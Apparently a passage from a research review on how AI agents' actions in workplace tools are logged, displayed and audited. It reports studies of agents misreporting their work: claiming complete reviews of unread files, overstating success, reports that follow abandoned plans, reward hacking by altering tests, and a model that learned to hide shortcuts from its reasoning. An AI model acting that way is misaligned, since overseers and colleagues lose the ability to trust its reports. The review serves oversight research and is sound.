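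Software practitioners can read the altered code and run tests on it, an advantage most other workers lack. An accountant can compare a supplier's old and new account numbers if the display shows both, but she can't run a test on her computer to prove that the new account belongs to the supplier. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether an accountant would have more or fewer doubts than a programmer, or which records would settle them.

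### The five readers' needs

The table applies these findings to the five readers of the invented payment. "Stated" means participants in at least one study asked for something similar or described the same concern, usually when discussing their own use of AI. "Inferred" means the cell comes from reasoning about the example.

| Reader | Question | Record that answers it | Moment it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
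| Requester | Did the agent do what I asked and nothing else? (Stated) | A short summary, with a list of every change (Stated) | Before a step that cannot be undone, and at the end (Stated) |
| Colleague who was away | What changed in this supplier's record? (Inferred) | A note saying who did what, when and why (Stated) | On opening the record after returning (Inferred) |
| Manager who approves payments | Has anyone confirmed the new account with the supplier? (Inferred) | An approval request that highlights the risky step (Stated) | Before the money leaves (Stated) |
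| Auditor | Who authorised the change, and what proves it? (Inferred) | A lasting log of actions, requests and permissions (Stated) | After a problem or at a scheduled review (Stated for problems, inferred for reviews) |
| Supplier | Where did the money go, and whom do I contact? (Inferred) | A message from the company with a named contact (Inferred) | When the payment fails to arrive (Inferred) |

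The requester's row has the best support because the studies mostly involved people who had given an agent a task themselves. The evidence for the other rows is less direct. For example, the participants who wanted to approve payments were thinking of their own purchases. A manager approving a payment that a colleague requested has not seen the original conversation and may need more background. She also needs to know that nobody called the supplier. Highlighting the change of bank details would not tell her that, so the approval request would also need a place to record the call.

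The colleague's note comes from the pricing study, where people saw what others had done with an AI system's advice. No participant was catching up on changes an agent had made while they were away. For the auditor, the evidence is that people who build or use agents wanted a lasting log. They may want it mainly to find out why something failed, whereas an auditor would also have to show that the right person gave permission.

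There is no evidence for the supplier's row, because these studies recruited people who used AI systems or helped to create them. A supplier may not know that an agent handled its payment. There is a similar gap for a caseworker's clients, who may be affected by an agent's work without ever seeing a screen that mentions it.

Meeting a need that people have stated clearly may still not help them. When the designers in the coffee study investigated a fault, most relied mainly on the agent's reasoning. One asked for a large latte, and the agent put a medium in the cart but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large. This was the kind of information that people ask for, but it was wrong. Only experiments can establish whether the displays people prefer help them catch such errors.

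## How workplace products show an agent's actions

Companies that sell team agents describe what they have decided to show, and to whom, in product documentation and published design rules. These documents are good evidence of what a product offers a team, but not of whether anyone reads what it shows or benefits from reading it. The sellers also write the documents themselves, and two pages about the same product sometimes contradict each other.

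### One request in Claude Tag

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, a team agent that works inside Slack, a workplace chat system. An administrator connects it to the team's files and other software, and anyone in a channel can give it work by typing @Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) compares this to working with a teammate, since one Claude serves the whole channel and anyone can pick up a task where the last person left off.

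The documentation shows one request in a channel with 19 members. At 9:02, Jordan asks what is still open before a product launch. Claude replies that it will look, and a checklist appears in the thread with four tasks: reading 14 open discussions, checking the launch plan, listing who each task is waiting on and drafting a summary. At 9:06, a colleague, Sam, asks Claude to include some quotes from vendors. Sam doesn't need to tag Claude, because Anthropic lets anyone in the channel redirect a task by replying in its thread. At 9:08, Claude reports that eight items are closed and three are open, the oldest of which is a venue contract waiting on the legal team.

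Claude writes the checklist and updates it as it works, so the checklist is a self-report. A tick beside "cross-checked the launch plan" shows that Claude marked the step as done, but not which version of the plan it opened or what it compared. In the invented payment example, a checklist like this could truthfully tick off "update bank details" and "schedule payment" and have no line for a phone call that nobody planned. Slack also doesn't notify people when someone edits a message, so they have to open the thread to see the checklist change.

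Messages can also disappear from the thread. If an employee writes "skip the call, it's urgent" and deletes the reply after Claude has read it, Claude will seem to her colleagues to have skipped the call unprompted. Anthropic stores a separate transcript that still contains the deleted reply, but most of the team can't open it.

Administrators see less than the launch announcement promised. It told them they could view "a log of everything that @Claude has done", including who requested each task. The following month, Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated that there was "no per-action log of every task and who asked", and the current version of that page has the same sentence. What administrators do have is scattered:

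| Part of the record | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Request, checklist, replies and result | Everyone in the channel |
| A message Claude posts in another channel | Members of that channel, with a line naming where the request came from and who last addressed Claude there |
| List of scheduled tasks, saved notes and network requests | The organisation's Owners, its most senior administrators |
| Full transcript, with tool calls and their results | Organisations on the Enterprise plan that have turned on a separate interface for compliance data |
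| Entry in the log of a connected system, such as the accounts software | Whoever can open that system's log |

To find out who asked for a change to bank details, an administrator would probably start with the last row and work backwards to the Slack thread. Code changes link to the thread they came from. For other connected systems, the documentation mentions only the agent's account name, so the administrator might have to match times by hand.

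Two gaps matter especially to an auditor. Anthropic warns that the list of network requests can miss some, so an auditor who finds no message to the supplier there cannot conclude that Claude sent none. An Owner can also set transcripts to be deleted automatically after 30 days or more without activity. Nobody is notified, and the organisation's audit log does not record the deletion.

### A named person for every task

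Linear, which makes a task tracker for software teams, has published rules for agents that work in the tracker. Its *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* asks that an agent always disclose that it is an agent, respond as soon as someone calls on it, and step back when asked. Under the rules, people should also be able to tell at a glance whether the agent is thinking, waiting for input, carrying out a step or finished, and to open its reasoning, tool calls and prompts. A colleague in a hurry can then check the status, while one investigating a fault can read the details from the same screen.

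The last rule is that "an agent cannot be held accountable", so a human keeps final responsibility. In *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK*, Senthil Nathan describes the problem that led Linear to build this rule into its software. Users would see an agent with dozens of tasks and no sign of who had assigned them, so anyone who disagreed with what the agent was doing didn't know whom to talk to. Linear now lets users assign a task only to a person and delegate it only to an agent, so every task that involves an agent also displays a human name.

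That establishes part of the fourth premise, that an action is tied to a person who answers for it, but the person named may not be the right one. In Linear, the agent's developer decides which kinds of permission to request, and whoever installs the agent decides which teams' work it can reach. The person assigned to the task may have made neither decision. If the agent then does damage through an overly broad permission, the screen shows the assigned person's name, which is the situation Elish warned about.

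The product had not fully met one aim of the rules. Senthil Nathan writes that most agents in Linear still answered with a single comment or update, and that the company was adding ways for them to show tool calls and reasoning.

### Microsoft's private view

Microsoft has made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about who can see an agent's actions. Its Copilot assistant for office software has an activity view, still in preview, that lists each agent's recent tasks, what the user asked for, the tools the agent used and the result. Users see only their own interactions with an agent, not their colleagues'. IT staff see only high-level usage figures in this view, although administrators can monitor agents through a separate security product.

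This view would suit the person who requested the payment but few of the others. The colleague who was away on Tuesday would see nothing, because he took no part in the conversation. An auditor who arrived months later would find the record gone, because the view keeps its history for 30 days. But an employee can ask the agent a clumsy question without her whole team reading it, and Erickson and Kellogg's work on chat systems suggests that people value that.

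A second view, in Microsoft's chat program Teams, gives more information to an "agent manager", a person the organisation appoints to oversee an agent. It divides the agent's work into sessions. Each session shows what triggered it (such as an email), the actions the agent took, an optional account of its reasoning, an AI-written summary and a status. Microsoft contradicts itself about who else can open this view. A table on its page includes ordinary users, for their own sessions, but the text below the table restricts the view to managers.

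Sessions in Teams end after 30 minutes without activity, so a request on Tuesday and a question about it on Thursday would appear in separate sessions, and the manager would have to connect them. If an action is missing from a session, Microsoft advises asking the agent's developer whether the software logged it correctly. As with Claude Tag's network list, a missing entry can mean that the action never happened or that it wasn't recorded.

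### What other products offer

Many products document less than these. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information available at the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. Ten gave users a detailed trace of actions and visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. They did not test the products, so some may show more than their documentation describes.

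Competition alone may lead companies to make their agents' actions more visible, since people find an agent easier to use when they can follow it. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified six recurring patterns in the 22 systems they analysed, one of which was showing the agent's thoughts, plans and actions. They still want regulators to require such displays, because a company could remove them for convenience or after finding in a test that users clicked more without them.

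Even detailed traces tend to show what an agent did more clearly than who had authority over it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers and engineering notes, and found clear descriptions of monitoring or traces in 37. Readers could often learn which tools an agent had, but a record of a tool call alone does not show who authorised it, whether anyone checked the result or what happens if someone objects.

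### Whose account the agent uses

The account an agent uses largely determines what a log can show about who authorised its actions.

Many agents act through the account of the person they work for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, points out that software often logs such an agent's actions exactly as if the user had taken them. For example, the accounts system would show that the requester changed the supplier's bank details at 10:42. An auditor could not tell from that entry whether the requester had typed the number or the agent had copied it from an attachment she never opened.

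An agent that borrows a user's access has no more access than she does. If the company doesn't let her edit supplier records, the agent can't edit them for her either. But the agent can still expose data when it answers in a shared space. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent takes questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because she can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them.

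The alternative is to give the agent its own account, which is what Claude Tag normally uses in channels. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that agents now keep working long after the person who asked has logged off, and that when several people steer one task, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply. The accounts system's log would then show that the agent changed the record, which rules out a human typing error, but it would not necessarily show who had asked.

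Access rights also change, because an administrator decides what the agent can reach in each channel, and everyone in the channel gets the same access through it. Anthropic acknowledges that a member who cannot open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel has that permission. Claude can also summarise a document that the requester's own account can't open. For a finance team, changing data is a bigger worry than reading it. Suppose the company lets one group of employees request payments and another edit bank details, so that no single person can redirect money. If the shared agent can edit bank details, anyone in the channel can ask it to do so, and the change will appear in the accounts system only as the work of a permitted user.

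*Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), a review by the security company Tenable, found that Claude Tag does not check what the person making a request in Slack may access in the connected system. Access depends instead on channel membership, and in most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel. Tenable recommends private channels for sensitive connections, and organisations can also restrict who may tag Claude. Anthropic plans an optional check that would allow an action only when both the channel and the requester have permission.

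Tenable also reported that for some services, such as Google Drive, Claude uses the login of the administrator who connected them. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that shared channels involve no personal credentials. If Tenable is right, Claude does not always act through its own account, and a log could show the name of an administrator who had nothing to do with the request.

In a channel, Claude can also ask to use the requester's account for a task. If she agrees, the work is limited to her permissions and recorded under her name. Only she can open the detailed session, and her colleagues see just what Claude posts, so access is tighter but the team sees less of the work.

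A third arrangement records both the user and the agent. The agent presents a delegated credential, a digitally signed pass with one field for each. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a version for chains of agents, in which each handoff adds another name. The log of the payment could then read "finance agent, for" followed by the requester's name. That is better evidence than either name alone, though it still wouldn't show that the requester had the authority to ask for the payment. The arrangement also assumes one user per request. South found no popular standard for agents that answer to several people at once, and a pass issued in Jordan's name would contain no information about Sam.

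Separate accounts for agents help a reader only if the log clearly marks them as agents' accounts. Microsoft offers agents a type of account that works like an employee's, for software that expects a human user. Its audit logs list actions from these accounts as user actions, so an investigator has to look up the account's identifier to find out that it belongs to an agent.

### Identifiers and logs beyond the team

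All these arrangements help people inside the company that runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also considers outsiders, particularly regulators and the businesses that agents deal with. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, across society as well as within a team.

One of their proposals is the agent identifier, a marker on an agent's output showing that an agent was involved. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the marker, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or just "an AI agent". For the payment, it would make sense to mark the bank transfer but not the reading of the invoice. Chan and colleagues suggest that in a financial transaction the bank, the other party or the company providing the bank's software might see the marker. It could also link to an "agent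 card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. A bank that found the transfer suspicious would then know whom to contact.

Their second proposal is the activity log, a record of an agent's inputs and outputs. They want logs from both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose tools it uses. If the old account number were missing from the agent's own log, the finance team might still find it in the accounts software's log. A third measure, real-time monitoring, would flag or pause certain actions as they happen, such as transfers above a set amount.

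A more detailed log is more useful, but it costs more to keep and reveals more about the people who use the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the risk and limiting both how much each record reveals and how many records a person can open. For instance, an auditor might have to give a reason for requesting the records of one payment, and not be allowed to browse the whole channel. They present these measures as options that need more research.

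Adoption has been uneven. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21, the researchers found no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Makers of business agents generally leave this disclosure to their customers, such as the finance team's company in the payment example.

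### Five displays of one payment

A company that has the right records must still choose how to present them. Here are five ways to show the invented payment, each with made-up wording.

| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Raw log line | `10:42:07 update_supplier status=success approval=auto duration=412ms request=7f3a` |
| Plain-language step | "Updated the supplier's bank details" |
| Before-and-after comparison | "Account ending 3308 changed to account ending 9921" |
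| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | "Amount matches invoice: yes. New account belongs to supplier: assumed from invoice, not confirmed" |
| Notice to the supplier | "We now hold an account ending 9921 for you and will pay 12,400 euros into it on Friday. If you did not ask for this change, please call our accounts manager" |

The raw log line records the event most precisely. It gives the time to the second, shows that no person approved the step, and includes a request number that links it to the payment a minute later. An engineer or auditor can use all of these details, but the line shows neither account number, and most of the finance team would not recognise "approval=auto" as a warning.

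Anyone can read a step described in plain language, including a colleague who is catching up. But the word "updated" makes a risky change sound routine, and the reader can't see the old number, where the new one came from or whether anybody approved it. If software generates the sentence by filling in a fixed phrase from the log, it is at least as accurate as the log, whereas a sentence written by the model is another self-report and can contain errors that the log doesn't.

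The before-and-after comparison lets the reader see what changed and check it against the invoice or an older statement. This check would expose a copying error but not a fraud, since the false number would match the false invoice. The comparison also works only if the old number was saved before the agent replaced it.

Only the checklist of requirements and assumptions would have an entry for the missing phone call. It lists each requirement beside the evidence for it, as the method of Vineis and colleagues does, whereas Claude Tag's checklist tracks only tasks. But the requirements checklist leaves out anything its writer didn't think of. A model that treated the invoice as reliable might never list account ownership as something to check, or might accept its own statement as evidence. The company could avoid these problems by writing the list itself and accepting only a named employee's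 record of the call as confirmation.

The supplier's notice leaves out nearly everything about how the change was made, including the chat message, the agent, the permissions and the employee who asked. But it reaches the only party that knows whether the new account is genuine before the money leaves. It works only if the company sends it to contact details it held before Tuesday, since a forged invoice may well include a forged email address too.

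## Whether agents' reports match what they did

In 2026, three groups of researchers compared agents' self-reports with logs of what the agents had done. They looked for two kinds of fault: leaving out something the reader needed, and making a claim that the log contradicted or did not support. The message about the invented payment had only the first fault, since it was accurate but did not mention the missing phone call.

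### How much a report leaves out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents to write and edit software for their own projects. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and contained 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report. They used a language model to split that message into separate claims, such as "all tests pass", and then matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

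Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, the average report accounted for 9.4% of the agent's actions (mean omission 0.906).

Much of that figure comes from the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Take a session with exactly those numbers. Each claim can match only one action, so even a flawless report would leave 55 actions unmatched, and omission could not fall below

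1 − 4/59 = 0.93

The median omission was 0.949, the score this session would get if its claims matched three actions. The mean is lower because some sessions were short. With four claims and ten actions, omission could be as low as 0.6. The measure also penalizes sentences that summarize several actions, since "updated seven files" counts as one action although it describes seven.

Counting omitted actions therefore partly measures how short a report is, and people often want short reports. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study asked for a short summary at the end of a task, and a report that listed all 59 actions would only duplicate the log.

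Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's other measure, recoverability, partly deals with this. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the list with the log. Here "updated seven files" can stand for seven writing actions. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of listed actions that were in the log) with recall (the share of logged actions that were on the list):

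F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The mean was 0.202 and the median 0.143.

Short reports still do badly on this measure. The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, so a short report tends to produce a short list. If the model correctly lists four of a session's 59 actions and nothing else, precision is 1 but recall is only 4/59, and F1 is 0.13. Twenty correct actions would score only about 0.5. A colleague who knows that an agent usually opens a file before editing it could infer more actions than the model was allowed to.

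Neither measure accounts for which actions matter. In the invented payment example, the agent took four actions and its message mentions the last two, so omission is 0.5, far better than average. A model reading the message could correctly list two changes to the accounts system, which gives an F1 of 0.67, more than three times the study's mean. But a person reading the message still would not know that the new account number came from an attachment. The missing phone call would not affect either score, because both measures count only actions that took place.

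Reports were almost equally thin whether or not the work needed fixing. In sessions where the developer later changed or deleted some of the agent's code, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the length of the session and report. Later edits are a rough sign of trouble, since people also change code that works, but the result suggests that managers can tell little about whether work needs fixing from how much a report leaves out.

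### When the agent departs from its plan

An agent may show a team its plan and then do something else. Its report could then describe either what it did or what it had planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this in the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. They calculated the share of each report's steps that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means that the report was closer to the plan than to the log.

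Suppose the finance agent plans to read the invoice, email the supplier, change the bank details and schedule the payment. The email fails, so the agent skips that step. It then reports that it emailed the supplier, changed the details and scheduled the payment. All three reported steps are in the plan, but only two of the three are in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

In the real sessions, reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. The median result was zero, and 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan. But the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Where agents had strayed furthest, their reports were typically closer to the plan than to the log.

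Some of this trend follows from how the measure is calculated. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence of steps in the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot match the plan more closely than it matches the log, whatever the agent writes. The sessions in which agents strayed furthest from their plans are better evidence, because the calculation does not force those reports towards the plan. The measure is still coarse, because it compares types of action, not particular files, and a typical report has only four claims to compare.

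Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not conclude that agents intend to mislead. A model might use the plan as an outline for its summary. Either way, a report that matches the plan a manager approved is not strong evidence that the agent followed that plan.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked whether the claims in agents' reports were true. They randomly sampled SWE-chat sessions and selected one report from each, which gave them 435 reports about work the agent had done. One author compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

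In this study, a claim is unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support, so an unfaithful claim may still be true. The study did not count a claim that a fix worked as unfaithful just because the agent had run no test. When evidence was missing, the authors left the claim unresolved but kept the report in the total, so the real share of unfaithful reports could be higher. Both studies used SWE-chat, so their findings reflect one group of developers and their agents more than findings from two separate datasets would.

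Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every result, but the search page still asked for 100 |
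| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent said a program did not print its completion message in trial mode, but the user had a trial run that contained the message |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

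The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They describe only errors that somebody noticed. The proportions among unnoticed errors could be quite different, because a failed fix soon becomes obvious, while a wrong explanation of why something broke may never come up again.

In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a shared program. The agent combined two sets of changes, checked that the result passed 225 tests, uploaded it and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request drew on. The user asked about the conflicts that the pull request still showed. The agent tried another upload, which changed nothing, before it found the right destination.

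The agent really did run the tests and upload the work, and a log would have shown every step succeeding. A reader could find the problem only by comparing where the work went with where the user had asked for it to go.

Resolving an unfaithful claim took an average of 4.29 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's recorded working time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the user's reading, thinking and typing, so the amount of human work is unknown. Users also seemed more annoyed in these exchanges, where Yang and colleagues labelled 40.28% of user messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. However, software that doesn't work would annoy people even if the agent had described it accurately.

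All these costs come from errors that users caught. In the finance team, an error that nobody caught before Friday could cost 12,400 euros.

### Reviews that skip files

Real sessions show what agents report in ordinary use, but each task is different and the correct answer is often unclear. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead set tasks that let them tell exactly what an agent had read. They asked agents to review a collection of files and report on it, including how they had scoped the review. Two of the five tasks used documents, with one asking agents to turn a software team's list of pending work into a planning brief and the other asking them to check a set of mathematical proofs. The other three were code reviews for security or reliability.

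Every collection was small enough for each model to handle all at once, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection. They tested 12 models with 20 runs per task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. By this generous standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. A separate model then compared each incomplete run with what the agent had told the user:

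- In 52.8% of incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 27.5%, it did not mention the gap.
- In 19.6%, it admitted that it had not covered everything.

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed the review was complete or did not mention that it was incomplete. Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all 1,140 runs, including those with complete reviews, the share was 55%.

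All 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, while 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 misled only by leaving out what the agent had not done. A reader who doubts a false claim can check it against the log. An omission is harder to catch because the reader has to know which files the agent should have read and think to ask about them.

The planted defects were sometimes in files the agents had not read. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their admission gave the user a reason to check further.

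Sharing the work among sub-agents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required agents to use sub-agents or forbade it. Requiring sub-agents produced more complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them.

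The way companies train models may be one cause of false reports. If a grader sees only the model's report, a convincing claim to have finished can earn a reward, and admitting failure may earn less. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading when an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In this test, the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. However, the test did not examine the cause, and OpenAI's training may have reduced false claims in other situations.

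These rates do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, an agent can do a task honestly and still describe it wrongly.

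### Reasons are harder to check than actions

A log can settle many claims about what an agent did, but not the agent's claims about why it did it. Even if the finance agent said it changed the supplier's record because of the invoice, it might have made the same change without seeing the invoice, because a team member had told it to.

Smyth and colleagues say that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer, and they treat this as a separate problem from overclaiming. They cite Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, as evidence.

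Researchers can look for a hidden influence by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the action changes. They could run the invented payment many times, with and without the word "urgent" in the request. If the agent asked for confirmation less often when the word was there, urgency must have affected what it did. Reasoning that mentioned only the invoice would then be incomplete, even if every sentence was true. A finance team can't run this experiment on a payment that has already been made.

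Training can also make stated reasoning less informative. A model trained to earn high scores sometimes learns shortcuts that raise its score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might alter a test so that faulty code passes. If developers try to prevent this by penalising the model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut, it could learn to keep taking shortcuts without writing about them.

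*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

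Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better. In a comparable run after Google had stopped the reasoning from being visible in this way, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty had made the model mention hacking less. The percentages come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

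At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Stated reasoning is therefore worth reading, but an admission is better evidence of a problem than the lack of one is of good behaviour. If the finance agent writes that it is guessing the account belongs to the supplier, the manager should take that seriously, but she learns very little if it doesn't mention a guess.

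Team members usually see less of a model's reasoning than Google's researchers did. The reasoning panels that Anthropic and OpenAI offer show summaries, which cannot restore a motive missing from the original text. In SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 11.5% of sessions, with a median length of 40 characters. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

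### Automatic checks

No team has time to compare every report with its log by hand, but simple software can do some of the comparison. Smyth and colleagues identified which files an agent had read by searching the log for lines from those files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used fixed rules to decide 45.2% of the claims in their study, for instance by searching the log for a file or command that a claim named. If an agent reported scheduling a payment of 12,400 euros, a finance team's software could likewise look for that payment.

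A claim like "the bug is fixed" takes more judgement to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave such claims to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked whether anything in the log supported them. They then judged 99 of the claims by hand without looking at the model's answers. They accepted 36, while the model accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 they rejected. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims in the whole collection were unsupported.

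In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. A checker might accept this claim because the session contained many commands involving tests. Some claims are also hard for people to judge. When the researchers first coded the claims, they allowed a middle answer, "partial", and chose it 77% of the time.

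Yang and colleagues had better results with FaithDetector, a checker they built with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It breaks a report into claims, uses their four categories to look for common problems, and gives the evidence for each verdict. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had annotated.

FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores for identifying unfaithful claims (88.91%) and faithful ones (97.21%). This gives both kinds of claim equal weight, even though faithful claims were much more common. When Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same records but simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it scored 80.42%.

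The separate error rates are more helpful for deciding whether to rely on the checker. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The published rates imply that the test included about 480 unfaithful claims, and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. The simpler request found only 60% of the unfaithful claims. A missed claim could do extra harm if the reader is less careful because the report has passed a check.

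FaithDetector's score cannot be compared directly with the poor result from Claude Haiku 4.5, because the models, instructions and claims were all different. The 99 hand-coded claims also came only from those that simple rules could not settle. Yang and colleagues graded FaithDetector against their own annotations, and they acknowledge that the tool and the annotations may share errors. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software had created a particular file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file. Yang and colleagues counted this as a false alarm because they accepted the file as a normal effect of the installation, though a strict auditor might also have flagged the claim.

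A checker is also limited to what the log records. If the log leaves out account numbers, the checker cannot confirm them. If an employee phoned the supplier and the log doesn't show the call, the checker might wrongly reject the claim that the supplier had confirmed the account. Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade the check if companies rewarded them for passing it, much as the model in Google's training run learned not to mention its shortcuts.

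### From coding to office work

Nearly all this evidence is about coding agents. Two of the three comparisons used SWE-chat, which contains sessions that developers on public projects chose to share. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for similar data about other work, but one collection recorded clicks and screen positions but nothing the agent wrote, and they did not process another in time. The closest evidence for office work comes from Smyth and colleagues' two document tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which attempted only those tasks, never covered every file in its 40 runs and gave a misleading report in 34 of them.

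Reports from office agents could be better or worse than those from coding agents. Paying one invoice takes far fewer actions than changing a program, so a two-line message can cover more of the work. But an accountant may find it harder than a programmer to catch a false claim. If an agent reports that the supplier confirmed the account, the accountant may have to call the supplier to check.

None of the three comparisons tested what people believed after reading a report. The "reader" in the recoverability measure was a language model, and the users in Yang and colleagues' cases had already noticed something wrong. A developer who has seen many agents write "Done" may read it as "ready for you to check", while a manager new to agents may think the work is finished.

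Yang and colleagues suggest that agents state what they have established, under what conditions, and what remains to be checked. For the hypothetical payment, the agent could report: "Bank details updated from the attached invoice and payment scheduled for Friday. I have not confirmed the new account with the supplier." The second sentence would give the manager the fact she most needs, but the agent would include it only if it recognised that the account needed confirming. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reports like this change what people do.

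## Whether people catch errors when shown an agent's steps

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The case for showing teams an agent's steps depends partly on the hope that a person reading the same record would do better. Several laboratory studies have tested this by giving people an agent's work, some of it wrong, and measuring how much they notice.

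### Explanations before agents

Earlier experiments mostly used AI systems that gave a single piece of advice. Only some participants saw an explanation with the advice. Researchers hoped that explanations would help people accept good advice and reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's work when it is wrong.

The results were often disappointing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an online experiment in which explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Overall, the explanations made no detectable difference.

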